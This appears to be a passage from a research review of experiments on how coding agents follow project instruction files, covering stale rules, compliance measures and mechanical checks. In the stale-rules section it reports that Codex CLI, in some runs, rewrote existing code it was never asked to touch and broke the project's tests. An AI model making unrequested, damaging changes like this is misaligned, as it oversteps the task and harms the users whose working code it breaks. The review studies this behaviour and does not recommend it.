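The examples in the task manager also resembled the new code much more closely, and the endpoint that lists tasks was nearly a template for the one the agent had to write. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made each handler need different arithmetic, so that an agent could not complete the whole series from one template. Since the placement of examples alone changed some agents' choices in the task manager, the lack of a close template could account for much of the gap.

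The type of choice probably matters too. Every endpoint that returns a task has to return its ID in some format, so that format is easy to see in the existing endpoints. Some choices in the other repository are easier to miss, such as whether to read a field directly or with a method that supplies a default value. An agent can write such a line without noticing that the project has a convention for it. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents followed the existing code less reliably on some choices, such as the response envelope.

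Proximity and type of choice seem more likely explanations than wording, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell. Researchers could repeat the no-standard condition twice, once with a request to follow conventions and once with one closely matching handler, and report each of the ten choices separately.

### Stale rules in 40 Python projects

Xu and Wu tested rules in the instruction files that harnesses load automatically. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests, and a request for a new feature. Implementing the feature involved four or five choices of convention. For each choice, the existing code consistently used one option and the instruction file required the other.

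The projects covered 16 kinds of choice, such as whether to use `print` or `logging`, and each kind appeared in both directions across the projects. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) received only the feature request, which did not mention conventions.

The agents matched the stale file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in 4.2%. The remaining choices matched neither. Codex CLI followed the file more often than Claude Code (93.9% vs. 86.4%).

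Claude Code mentioned the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the existing code in 79 of its 80 final replies, yet 86.2% of the choices in those 79 runs followed CLAUDE.md. In one reply, it listed existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", wording that treats the code as what needs correcting.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. In one project it replaced an enumeration called `Column` with string constants. The project's original tests failed when the researchers restored them, because the tests could no longer import `Column`.

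The original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs with rewrites, which involved 12 of the 40 projects. An agent that rewrites a module can also change the tests to match, so some of the rewritten code may have worked in isolation. Other code that relied on the old interfaces would still have broken, and nobody had asked for the rewrites.

In the other 160 runs, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. In that sentence, they told the agent that when documentation and code disagree, it should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list each inconsistency in its final reply.

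| Result | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

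Across both agents, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The stale file stayed the same, so the agents could evidently find and copy the project's real conventions once they were told to.

### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute the behavior to the instruction hierarchy, which ranks an instruction file above code that arrives as tool output. They add that a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command even if it only describes the code as it was when the line was written, so it keeps the authority of an instruction after it is outdated.

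If this explanation is right, agents should follow a stale rules file even after they have read the code and noticed the conflict. Adding a sentence that gives the code precedence should make them follow the code instead, because the model also receives that sentence as an instruction.

Both predictions held, although the evidence for the first comes mostly from Claude Code. Codex CLI's replies rarely show whether it noticed a conflict, though its 20 rewrites suggest that it did in those runs.

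The predictions do not rule out the simpler explanation that agents prefer an explicit statement to an example. The added sentence is also an explicit statement, so it should work under either explanation. In all 320 runs, the rule was an instruction and the code was tool output.

The STYLE.md experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations. Harnesses do not normally load a file with that name, so the agents probably had to open it with a tool, as they did the code, yet they still followed it. The task apparently told them to reread the file, which may have given it authority. That could fit Xu and Wu's explanation, but it would mean that the user's endorsement of a text matters more than the channel it arrives through.

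Ranking by source also doesn't explain why Claude Code followed the file more for some kinds of choices than for others. It followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration, although those rules were in the same file as the others. New code often has to work with amounts and settings that existing modules already handle, so following the file there may have been harder or riskier. This is only a guess, and agents in the STYLE.md experiment followed the written rule on money every time.

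The added sentence combines two instructions, to follow the code and to report inconsistencies, which Xu and Wu did not test separately. Claude Code already reported the conflicts without the sentence, so the instruction to follow the code probably caused its change. For Codex CLI, the instruction to report might also have helped, by making it compare the written rules with the code before writing. Xu and Wu also recommend that harness developers put the same rule in the system prompt, but they tested it only in the user's instruction file.

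### How often instruction files go stale

Instruction files for agents can fall out of date even in large, active projects. When Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its files for agents described the dashboard as using React 18 for another 13 days. Xu and Wu also found that for 24 days, the AGENTS.md file in Codex CLI's own repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

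Studies disagree on how often teams edit instruction files. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies had committed 73.8% of their AI configuration files once and never changed them. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that 59% to 67% of instruction files in public repositories changed in more than one commit. The company figure also includes other configuration, such as settings and reusable commands, and is based on only about 14 months of history, which may explain part of the difference.

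Neither figure measures staleness directly, because an unedited file can still be correct and an edited file can keep outdated lines. Outdated lines in edited files are a concern because *Agent READMEs* found that developers mostly add text and delete very little. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that CLAUDE.md files tend to accumulate instructions over time.

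Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched the instruction files of 356 public repositories for stale references, meaning names of functions, files and other code elements that had existed when a team first committed the instruction file but had since disappeared. They found at least one in 23.0% of the repositories. However, only 1.27% of the references they checked were stale, and the median affected repository had one.

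Even those figures are rough. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the references flagged as stale and found that only 32 were. But the method also missed references that a team had added in later edits.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,602 instruction files and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. They also tracked correct mentions over time. When a path disappeared, developers or their agents removed or corrected 61% of the outdated mentions, usually in the same commit that changed the code. Mentions not fixed in that commit tended to stay wrong for months.

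Instruction files therefore seem fairly accurate about names and locations. These studies do not measure how often coding conventions become outdated, which is the kind of conflict tested in the experiments above. A script can check whether a folder exists, but not whether a team still wants to use `print`.

### Stale commands and folders

A wrong path causes a different kind of harm from a wrong convention. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three stale lines taken from open-source projects: a command for running tests, the location of a file, and a procedure for adding a component. They added small bugs to the code and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, to fix them. The line was stale in some runs, corrected in others and missing in the rest.

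| Stale line | Runs that used the old path, with the line left stale | With the line corrected | With the line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| File location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

The line giving the wrong file location had no effect because no task needed that file. The stale test command mattered because every fix ended with a test run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check after fixing the bug ran no tests. The command had failed, but Sonnet had piped its output through another program, so the shell reported success.

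The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, regardless of the line's content. An old path eventually produced an error or an empty result, and the agents then searched for the new path. An outdated convention causes no such failure, since code that uses `print` still runs in a project that has moved to `logging`.

Correcting the stale test command was also more useful than deleting it. Sonnet typically needed 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale command and 5.8 with the correct one. Deleting the command left the figure at 7.8 because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

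In the 133 runs where the agents used an old path, they mentioned the mismatch in only 21 final replies and never corrected the instruction file, so the problem remained for the next session. Claude Code reported conflicts over conventions much more reliably, but evidently it does not do so for every kind of stale line.

### When the rule is right and the code is old

The file was the outdated source in all 40 of Xu and Wu's projects. Their 91.4% result therefore shows that agents obey the added sentence, but not that obeying it usually leads to the right choice. A team changing a convention may write the new rule first and update the code over several months, during which the code is the outdated source.

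In the ID example, suppose a team decides that all endpoints should return IDs as strings and adds that rule to CLAUDE.md while six older endpoints still return numbers. CLAUDE.md and the code would disagree, just as they do when the file is stale, but here the sentence would point the agent to the wrong source.

| What is out of date | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction file | The agent usually follows the outdated rule | The agent usually follows the current code |
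| The existing code | The agent usually follows the current rule | The agent would probably copy the old code, though Xu and Wu did not test this |

The benefit at risk is substantial. In the open-source repositories that Zhu and colleagues used, a rule in the instruction file nearly always led agents to adopt a new response format, even though every local handler used the old one. A team in the middle of a migration would want that result.

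Rules that the existing code already breaks are common in at least one category, import rules. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which other parts or libraries. They confirmed that the code broke 33 of them (18%) on the day the rule was written. In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. One project banned imports of Material UI, a library of interface components, because the team was "actively removing" it. The code had 132 such imports when the team wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study.

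By contrast, the automatic check flagged only four rules that the code had followed at first and broken later. When a rule of this kind and the code disagreed, the code was usually older, so a general preference for existing code would often favour what the team was trying to remove. This may not hold for rules about style or naming. A few leftover imports also don't make a convention, so an agent might reasonably decide that the sentence does not apply to them.

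The sentence also asks the agent to report the conflict, which limits the damage because a user who reads the reply will see that the agent set a rule aside. This helps less when agents work unattended and nobody reads their replies closely. A user could instead add the sentence only to projects whose documentation is known to be old, or ask the agent to report each conflict without giving the code precedence.

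Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change in each migration rule. For the ID example, the file could explain that new endpoints return strings and that the six older ones will change later. An agent would then have no reason to treat the old endpoints as evidence that the rule is out of date. If the user's file also contained the general sentence about following existing code, the agent would have two conflicting instructions in the same message. The more specific one should take precedence, but these experiments did not test that case.

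## What instruction files change in practice

In the experiments on stale rules, researchers deliberately wrote instruction files that contradicted the code. Real instruction files contain much more than coding conventions, and most studies of these files measure whether agents complete tasks rather than whether they follow the rules.

### What developers write in them

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2026) studied rule files for Cursor, an AI code editor, from 401 public repositories. They developed categories by reading the files from 30 repositories, then had a language model label every line in the full set.

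| Category | Example | Repositories | Share of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guidelines | Cache expensive operations | 89% | 33% |
| Project information | How to build the project, or what a folder contains | 85% | 35% |
| Conventions | Prefer functional components to class components | 84% | 15% |
| Directives aimed at the model | Ask clarifying questions when context is missing | 50% | 8% |
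| Examples | A link to a good pull request | 50% | 9% |

Conventions appear in most repositories but make up only 15% of the lines. Some are specific to a project's tools, such as a rule to use WordPress's `@wordpress/element` package instead of importing React directly. Many guidelines are advice that any experienced developer already knows, such as "Maintain module separation of concerns". Nearly 29% of all lines were exact duplicates. Developers often copied these from templates or library documentation.

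In 38% of the repositories, the files also included an instruction to follow existing patterns, similar to the one in Zhu and colleagues' task description.

These repositories adopted rule files early, and many tools have since settled on AGENTS.md. OpenAI has contributed the format to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) lists Cursor and GitHub Copilot's coding agent among the adopters, but warns that adoption isn't evidence.

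*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a census from October 2026, covers 22,854 popular, active repositories, whether or not they are known to use agents. It traces the history of 8,393 AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in their top-level folders. A repository can have at most one of each, so at least 18% of the repositories had an instruction file, and probably no more than 37%.

### Effects on task success and cost

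*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents solve problems. The researchers used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues in popular Python projects. They also built CTXBENCH, a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written instruction files.

Four agent-model combinations attempted each task without an instruction file and with an agent-generated one. On CTXBENCH, they also attempted the tasks with the developers' own file.

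| Agent and model | CTXBENCH tasks solved, no file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 percentage points and generated files lowered it by about 2 points, but either difference could be due to chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (*p* = 0.038). Generated files lowered success by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite. They also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, while the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

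Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the extra cost to agents following the instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more files. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of that gap exists because the files that mention `uv` mostly belong to projects that use it. But agents also used project-specific tools more with an instruction file than without one, which is better evidence that they follow these files. These results cover tools and commands, and don't show whether agents follow instructions about code style.

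Generated files mostly repeated documentation that agents could find anyway. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average. They therefore recommend that developers include only what the repository does not already document, such as unusual conventions.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear benefit with newer models either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code succeeded in 53% of runs without AGENTS.md and 56% with it, while GPT-5.5 in Codex succeeded in 59% without it and 57% with it. But the experiment had only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculated that it would detect a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, so it adds little to the larger study's findings on success rates.

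In Khatri's analysis, the runs that came closest to passing failed because of mistakes in design or implementation, not because the agent lacked a fact about the repository. In one task, the agent had to refresh an authentication token proactively, but it only retried after a failure.

An instruction file can still change how an agent works. In one of Khatri's projects, AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite 2.4 times per run with the file and 3.7 times without it. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, so it is suggestive at best.

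### Passing tests and keeping conventions

These success rates do not measure whether agents followed a project's conventions. If AGENTS.md specifies string IDs but the tests also accept numbers, a study that measures only success will find no effect even when every agent follows the instruction.

The success rate can also change for reasons unrelated to compliance. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 Python bug-fixing tasks, with and without rule files. Claude Code solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules. It solved 63.8% with rules the researchers had written as good practice, and the same share with rules drawn at random from public repositories.

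Agents scored about as well with instruction files for the wrong kind of programming, such as React rules for Python tasks (58.6%), as with matching files (56.9%). An agent cannot apply a React rule while fixing a Python bug, so following the rules cannot explain the score with mismatched files.

The gain may be mostly noise. No single rule file did significantly better than having none, and in a second experiment on the same tasks, three rounds without rules averaged 60.3%.

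A small experiment in Umans' *Can coding agents actually follow your codebase's rules?* measured compliance in the code itself. Nine combinations of model and tool wrote tests for the same 431 lines of Python. The instructions in the repository's AGENTS.md were to write comments in a `# Given`, `# When`, `# Then` format and to put fixtures, which are functions that prepare data for tests, in shared `conftest.py` files.

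Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI wrote tests that ran 89% of the target code, but none used the comment format. GPT-5.1 Codex in Cursor used the format in every test but covered only 54% of the code. Judging by coverage alone would favour the Gemini tests, even though they ignored the convention. Only one of the nine setups put any fixtures in a shared file, and it put only one of its three fixtures there. Each setup ran once on one module, so the results are weak evidence about which tool is better.

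### File structure and compliance

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured compliance with a single rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. A line in CLAUDE.md required the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. The comment never appeared in the 1,669 functions that agents wrote without the rule, so any agent that wrote it was following the rule.

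The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five tasks in one TypeScript project, with 50 sessions for each condition.

| What McMillan varied | Conditions | Functions that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Five positions, from top to bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two files in subfolders | 68%, 68%, 62% |
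| Contradicting instruction in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 64%, 64% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For length and contradiction, McMillan also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results:

BF₁₀ = P(data | effect) / P(data | no effect)

The Bayes factor was 0.096 for length and 0.053 for the contradiction, so the results were about 10 and 19 times more probable if these features had no effect than under the alternative McMillan specified.

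The evidence on rule position and number of files is weaker. Compliance was 5.9 percentage points lower with the rule at the bottom than at the top, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the data would fit a true drop of almost 12 points. This contradicts McMillan's argument that the experiment rules out effects above about 6 points.

The contradiction was also fairly mild. AGENTS.md banned ordinary comments inside functions, while CLAUDE.md required one particular comment, and the agent could have treated that comment as an exception. Two rules that require conflicting ID formats might cause more trouble.

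These results do not support the common advice to keep CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines, at least for compliance in files of up to 500 lines. They also do not support the advice to put instructions at the end of a prompt, though they cannot rule out a moderate effect of position. A short file may still be easier for people to maintain.

### Compliance within a session

The type of task mattered more than the structure of the file. Compliance was 71% when the agent built an analytics dashboard and 45% when it refactored an existing sidebar. It also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions. If *p* is the probability of compliance, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and they fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function:

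odds after *n* more functions = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ

An agent that complies 80% of the time at first complies about 69% of the time ten functions later, as its odds of complying fall from 4 to about 2.25.

The decline was steep for the dashboard and mild for the sidebar, but a third large task, adding a login system, showed no overall decline. In sessions with at least one omission, the first omission typically came at the fourth function. The agent still complied in 55% of the functions after it, so it had not lost the rule altogether. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

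Compliance was far lower than in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, whose agents followed a rule in an instruction file in all 60 runs. One of those agents also used Sonnet 4.6. But each run in that experiment involved one endpoint, while three of McMillan's tasks averaged at least 15 functions. On McMillan's two tasks with about one function each, compliance was 83% and 84%, so the amount of code explains only part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues also stated that their rule had priority, which may have helped.

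Mohammadi and colleagues found no such decline, perhaps because they apparently told agents to reread STYLE.md as part of the tasks. McMillan recommends reminding agents of a rule during the session, but did not test this. An experiment could repeat the dashboard task with and without a reminder after every few functions.

### Prohibitions and positive instructions

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether telling an agent what not to do works better than telling it what to do. They started with 18 rules, removed one at a time, and measured success on 35 tasks. Success fell by more than 5 percentage points when they removed any of three prohibitions, which banned refactoring unrelated code, adding dependencies and changing unrelated files. It rose by more than 5 points when they removed any of four positive instructions, including "Follow the existing code style and conventions of the repository".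 The other 11 rules made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer prohibitions, but the evidence is weak. Removing the refactoring ban had the largest effect, a 20-point drop, but even that would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. The test that supports the overall pattern (*p* = 0.029) leaves out 11 rules, two of them prohibitions, because their effects fell below a 5-point cutoff. A test that doesn't depend on this cutoff gives *p* ≈ 0.13. When the researchers applied each rule alone, the ban on new dependencies was also among the three rules that broke the most previously solved tasks.

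The benchmark may also favour small changes, because they are often enough to pass and broader ones can break something else. A rule to follow the existing style might lower the success rate slightly while making the code fit the project better. The experiment did not measure how well the code fit the project.

For many conventions, a prohibition alone is incomplete. "Do not return numeric IDs" leaves the agent to choose another format, whereas "Return IDs as strings, not numbers" specifies which format to use.

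### Written rules and mechanical checks

A written rule works only if the model follows it, so many projects also enforce conventions with software. A formatter rewrites the layout of code. A linter searches code for patterns the project bans. A hook is a script that runs at a set point, such as before a command or a commit, and can block the action if a check fails.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) recorded 118 failures by coding agents in a personal repository of notes and small Python scripts, nearly all within six weeks. The fixes included 23 written rules and 38 pieces of code or configuration, such as hooks and lint checks. The other 57 corrected only the affected document. The records could not show whether 71 of the failures happened again, so they are a poor basis for comparing written rules with code or configuration.

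Replaying five past failures with and without their fixes gives a more direct but very small comparison. One failure involved a written ban on em dashes in cover letters. The ban was present in every run, but two older Claude models broke it in 2 of 12 drafts. One of those two runs had no lint check, and the agent committed the letter with the dash. In the other, the lint check rejected the commit and the agent removed the dash.

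A check for outdated counts in the documentation also worked. All three runs without it left wrong numbers in place, while both completed runs with it corrected them. By contrast, a written rule about estimating task time had no visible effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave inflated estimates in two of three runs both with and without the rule.

The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote no em dashes in six drafts, so some checks may become unnecessary as models improve. The repository is mostly prose, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi classified only four of the 118 failures as rule violations. The study is therefore more useful as an illustration of how checks work than as a measure of their value for coding conventions.

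Two other papers support enforcement. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns the rules in an instruction file into automatic checks. According to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's summary, the system raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. *EviACT* (2026) compares checks that block an agent with checks that only report. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 81.0% of SWE-bench Lite tasks with blocking and 72.7% without it. These figures measure task success rather than compliance, but they suggest that agents do not always act on warnings they can ignore.

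In Sharma's scheme, the type of check depends on the rule. Rules about the agent's working process need software that intercepts its actions, rules about source code need a parser, and rules about how modules depend on each other need a dependency graph. For architectural rules that code cannot check, *ContextCov* relies on a language model's judgment, which brings back some of the uncertainty of a written rule.

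Automatic checks also make mistakes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's hook against destructive commands blocked a harmless documentation edit because the commit message or search text quoted a forbidden command. It also missed some real uses of `git reset --hard` because it only matched commands with no options between `git` and `reset`.

### One convention in three forms

Suppose a Python project reports progress with `logging` instead of `print`. The team could write this convention as general advice or as a testable rule, or enforce part of it with Ruff, a Python linter.

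| Form | Wording or setting | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague advice | "Use proper logging." | A reviewer can use it to object to missing or unhelpful messages | An agent may consider `print` good enough |
| Testable rule | "In `src/`, report progress with `logging`, not `print()`." | A reviewer can point to each violation | An agent may still forget it, and a reviewer may overlook the mistake |
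| Linter check | Ruff's rule T201, applied to `src/` | Direct calls to `print()`, whoever wrote them | Output through `sys.stdout.write()`, and missing or unhelpful log messages |

The linter can also flag legitimate code, such as a command-line tool that has to print its result. An agent could satisfy the check by deleting a useful progress message. The testable rule is worth keeping alongside the linter because it specifies the replacement, so the agent can use `logging` from the start.

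A formatter can make written rules about layout unnecessary. The ID format is harder to check with a linter, because the line that returns `task.id` may not show its type. A test that runs the endpoint, accepts `"1"` and rejects `1` would catch the error.

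## Scoring only the rules that oppose a default

An agent that returns numeric IDs by default will satisfy a rule requiring them even if it ignores the rule. A compliance rate that includes many such rules overstates how well agents follow instructions.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que et al., 2026) gives a separate score for against-default rules, which require something the model would not do unprompted.

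### The rules and the tasks

The researchers collected recurring requirements from instruction files, contribution guides and tool definitions in public GitHub projects, and split them into single rules. They filled gaps with rules that language models proposed and people reviewed. The resulting library has 642 rules, of which they label 282 as against the default, 115 as matching the default and 245 as neutral.

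They then built 60 coding tasks, such as fixing a bug in a web service or writing a test, in which the user gives instructions over several turns. Each task comes with 25 to 35 rules in up to five places: the system prompt, tool descriptions, descriptions of skills (reusable sets of instructions, each for one kind of job), a project file such as CLAUDE.md, and the user's request.

Many rules never become relevant. For example, a rule about validating configuration changes doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't change any configuration. Only 10 to 27 rules per task can be scored, and 256 rules from the library received at least one verdict. If one missing file breaks several rules, the scoring counts only the most serious failure.

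Twelve models attempted each of the 60 tasks three times, and these 2,160 runs produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts. The absolute pass rates depend on the choice of tasks, because the researchers picked the 60 from 80 candidates partly for how well they separated the models.

### Finding a default by withholding the rule

Huang and colleagues ran the tasks on nine models with the rule withheld to find out what the models do by default. They labelled a behavior the default when at least five of the models showed it. For example, a ban on extra documentation files goes against the default if six of the nine models create such a file without the rule, and matches the default if six create none.

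The researchers could trace the labels of only 287 of the 642 rules to this probe. Most of the other labels come from earlier curation, and the origin of 36 is unknown. Of the verdicts on against-default rules, 44% depend on a label from the probe, 47% on a curated label and 9% on a label of unknown origin.

Each label describes what most of the nine models do, so it can be wrong for a particular model. Up to four models could follow an "against-default" rule without being given it. The separate score therefore reduces coincidental compliance but does not eliminate it.

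The method is also somewhat circular, because five of the nine probe models were among the twelve that the researchers later scored. This seems to matter little, since the gap between the two scores averaged 6.1 percentage points for those five models and 5.6 for the seven that had no part in the labelling.

### Two accuracy scores

Let *E* be the set of pass-or-fail verdicts for one model, and let *A* be the verdicts in *E* that concern against-default rules. For each verdict *v*, *z*(*v*) is 1 if the model followed the rule and 0 if it did not. Overall accuracy is

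Acc = (1/|*E*|) × Σ *z*(*v*), summed over every *v* in *E*

and against-prior accuracy is

AP-Acc = (1/|*A*|) × Σ *z*(*v*), summed over every *v* in *A*

Overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and accuracy on the rules that oppose a default ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%. Every model scored lower on those rules than overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points.

These gaps understate the difference between the two kinds of rule, because overall accuracy already includes the against-default rules. If *p* is their share of the verdicts and *R* is the accuracy on all other rules, then

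Acc = *p* × AP-Acc + (1 − *p*) × *R*

Across the twelve models, 19,449 of the 37,616 verdicts concern against-default rules, so *p* is about 0.517. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.9% overall and 78.6% on the against-default rules. Solving for *R* gives

*R* = (85.9 − 0.517 × 78.6) / 0.483 ≈ 94%

The difference between against-default rules and all others is therefore about 15 points, not 7.3. The calculation uses the share pooled across all twelve models. Each model's own share differs slightly because the models did not all have the same chances to follow each rule, so the last column below is approximate.

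| Model | All rules | Against-default rules | Gap (points) | All other rules, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 | 87% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 | 83% |
| Qwen-3.6-Max | 76.7% | 71.7% | 5.1 | 82% |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% | 5.4 | 82% |
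| Kimi-K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% | 6.1 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 | 81% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% | 5.9 | 80% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 | 82% |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 | 78% |

The "other" rules include both neutral rules and rules that match the default, so the 94% for Opus is not its accuracy on default-matching rules alone.

The separate score changes some comparisons. Opus 4.7 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 3.4 points overall but by only 0.1 on the against-default rules, so almost all of its lead comes from the other rules. But an average over many rules can hide large differences on one of them. In McMillan's test of the `// @tracked` comment, Opus 4.7 added the comment to 82.0% of its functions and Sonnet 4.6 to 67.7% with the same CLAUDE.md, although Opus ran in a newer version of Claude Code with extra reasoning switched on.

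The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the cases in which all twelve models had a clear pass or fail. Every model's gap stayed above zero when they allowed for the limited number of tasks, but they could not distinguish any two models adjacent in the ranking.

### How much depends on the judge

About 87% of the verdicts involve a judge model, GPT-5.2, which read the record of a run and voted three times on whether the agent had followed a rule. To see how much the choice of judge mattered, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of 200 verdicts. Both models gave a clear label in 116 cases and agreed on 62.1% of those.

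That is only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what two judges would reach by handing out their labels at random, each at its usual rate. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here kappa was 0.163, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. An earlier version of the GPT judge agreed more closely with human labels, matching them on 69.0% of 919 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.515.

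The judge's unreliability makes the accuracy figures doubtful, but random mistakes cannot explain the gap. If a judge reverses a share *e* of its verdicts at random, any true difference between two groups of rules is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With 20% of verdicts reversed, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 12. A judge could create a false gap only by treating the two groups differently, for instance by judging rules that oppose its own habits more strictly. Huang and colleagues did not keep the second judge's individual verdicts, so nobody can recalculate the gap with Claude's labels.

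The best evidence against this worry comes from the subset of 5,013 verdicts that involved no judge model. Software decided these by searching for text patterns, parsing the code, comparing files or running a command. In this subset, the gap was still positive for all twelve models and averaged 13.09 points.

That looks more than twice as large as the 5.81-point average for the full set. The researchers attribute the increase to the kinds of rule that software can check, but most of it occurs because against-default rules make up a much smaller share of the automatically checked verdicts, so they pull down the overall accuracy less. The formula above removes this effect.

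| Verdicts | Share on against-default rules | Average gap | Estimated contrast with all other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37,616 | 52% | 5.81 points | About 12 points |
| The 5,013 checked automatically | 19% | 13.09 points | About 16 points |

The two sets therefore agree fairly well. The automatic subset has only 977 verdicts on against-default rules, or about 27 per model in each round, so a few difficult rules could strongly affect its results.

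The gap doesn't seem to come from curated labels either. It averaged 11.8 points for the rules with traceable probe labels, and 10.2 when the researchers required seven of the nine probe models to agree. These figures, too, come from a different mix of rules, so they aren't directly comparable with 5.81.

### Whether against-default rules are simply harder

A rule can oppose a default because it asks for extra work. Suppose agents rarely update a project's change log unprompted. A rule that requires an update then opposes the default, but an agent that breaks it may just have missed one more step at the end of a long task. The labels in *Harness-IF* cannot distinguish this from a failure caused by an existing habit of doing something else.

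Some types of rule are harder to follow than others. Agents passed 70.9% of checks on output control, which includes rules about the language of a reply, and 82.6% of checks on numerical limits. They followed rules phrased as preferences 90.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for requirements and bans. If the rules that oppose a default are concentrated in the harder types, the type of rule explains part of the gap.

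Where a rule appears can distort the comparison in the same way. Every scored rule in the user's request happened to go against a default, and agents followed those rules only 54.5% of the time. But this explains little of the gap, because leaving these rules out would raise the average accuracy on against-default rules from about 72% to 73%.

Agents broke 23.8% of the rules that require an action or set a minimum, and 20.8% of those that forbid an action or set a maximum. This small difference only weakly supports the advice in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* to prefer prohibitions. Rules of the first type account for 77% of all failures, but mainly because there are so many of them.

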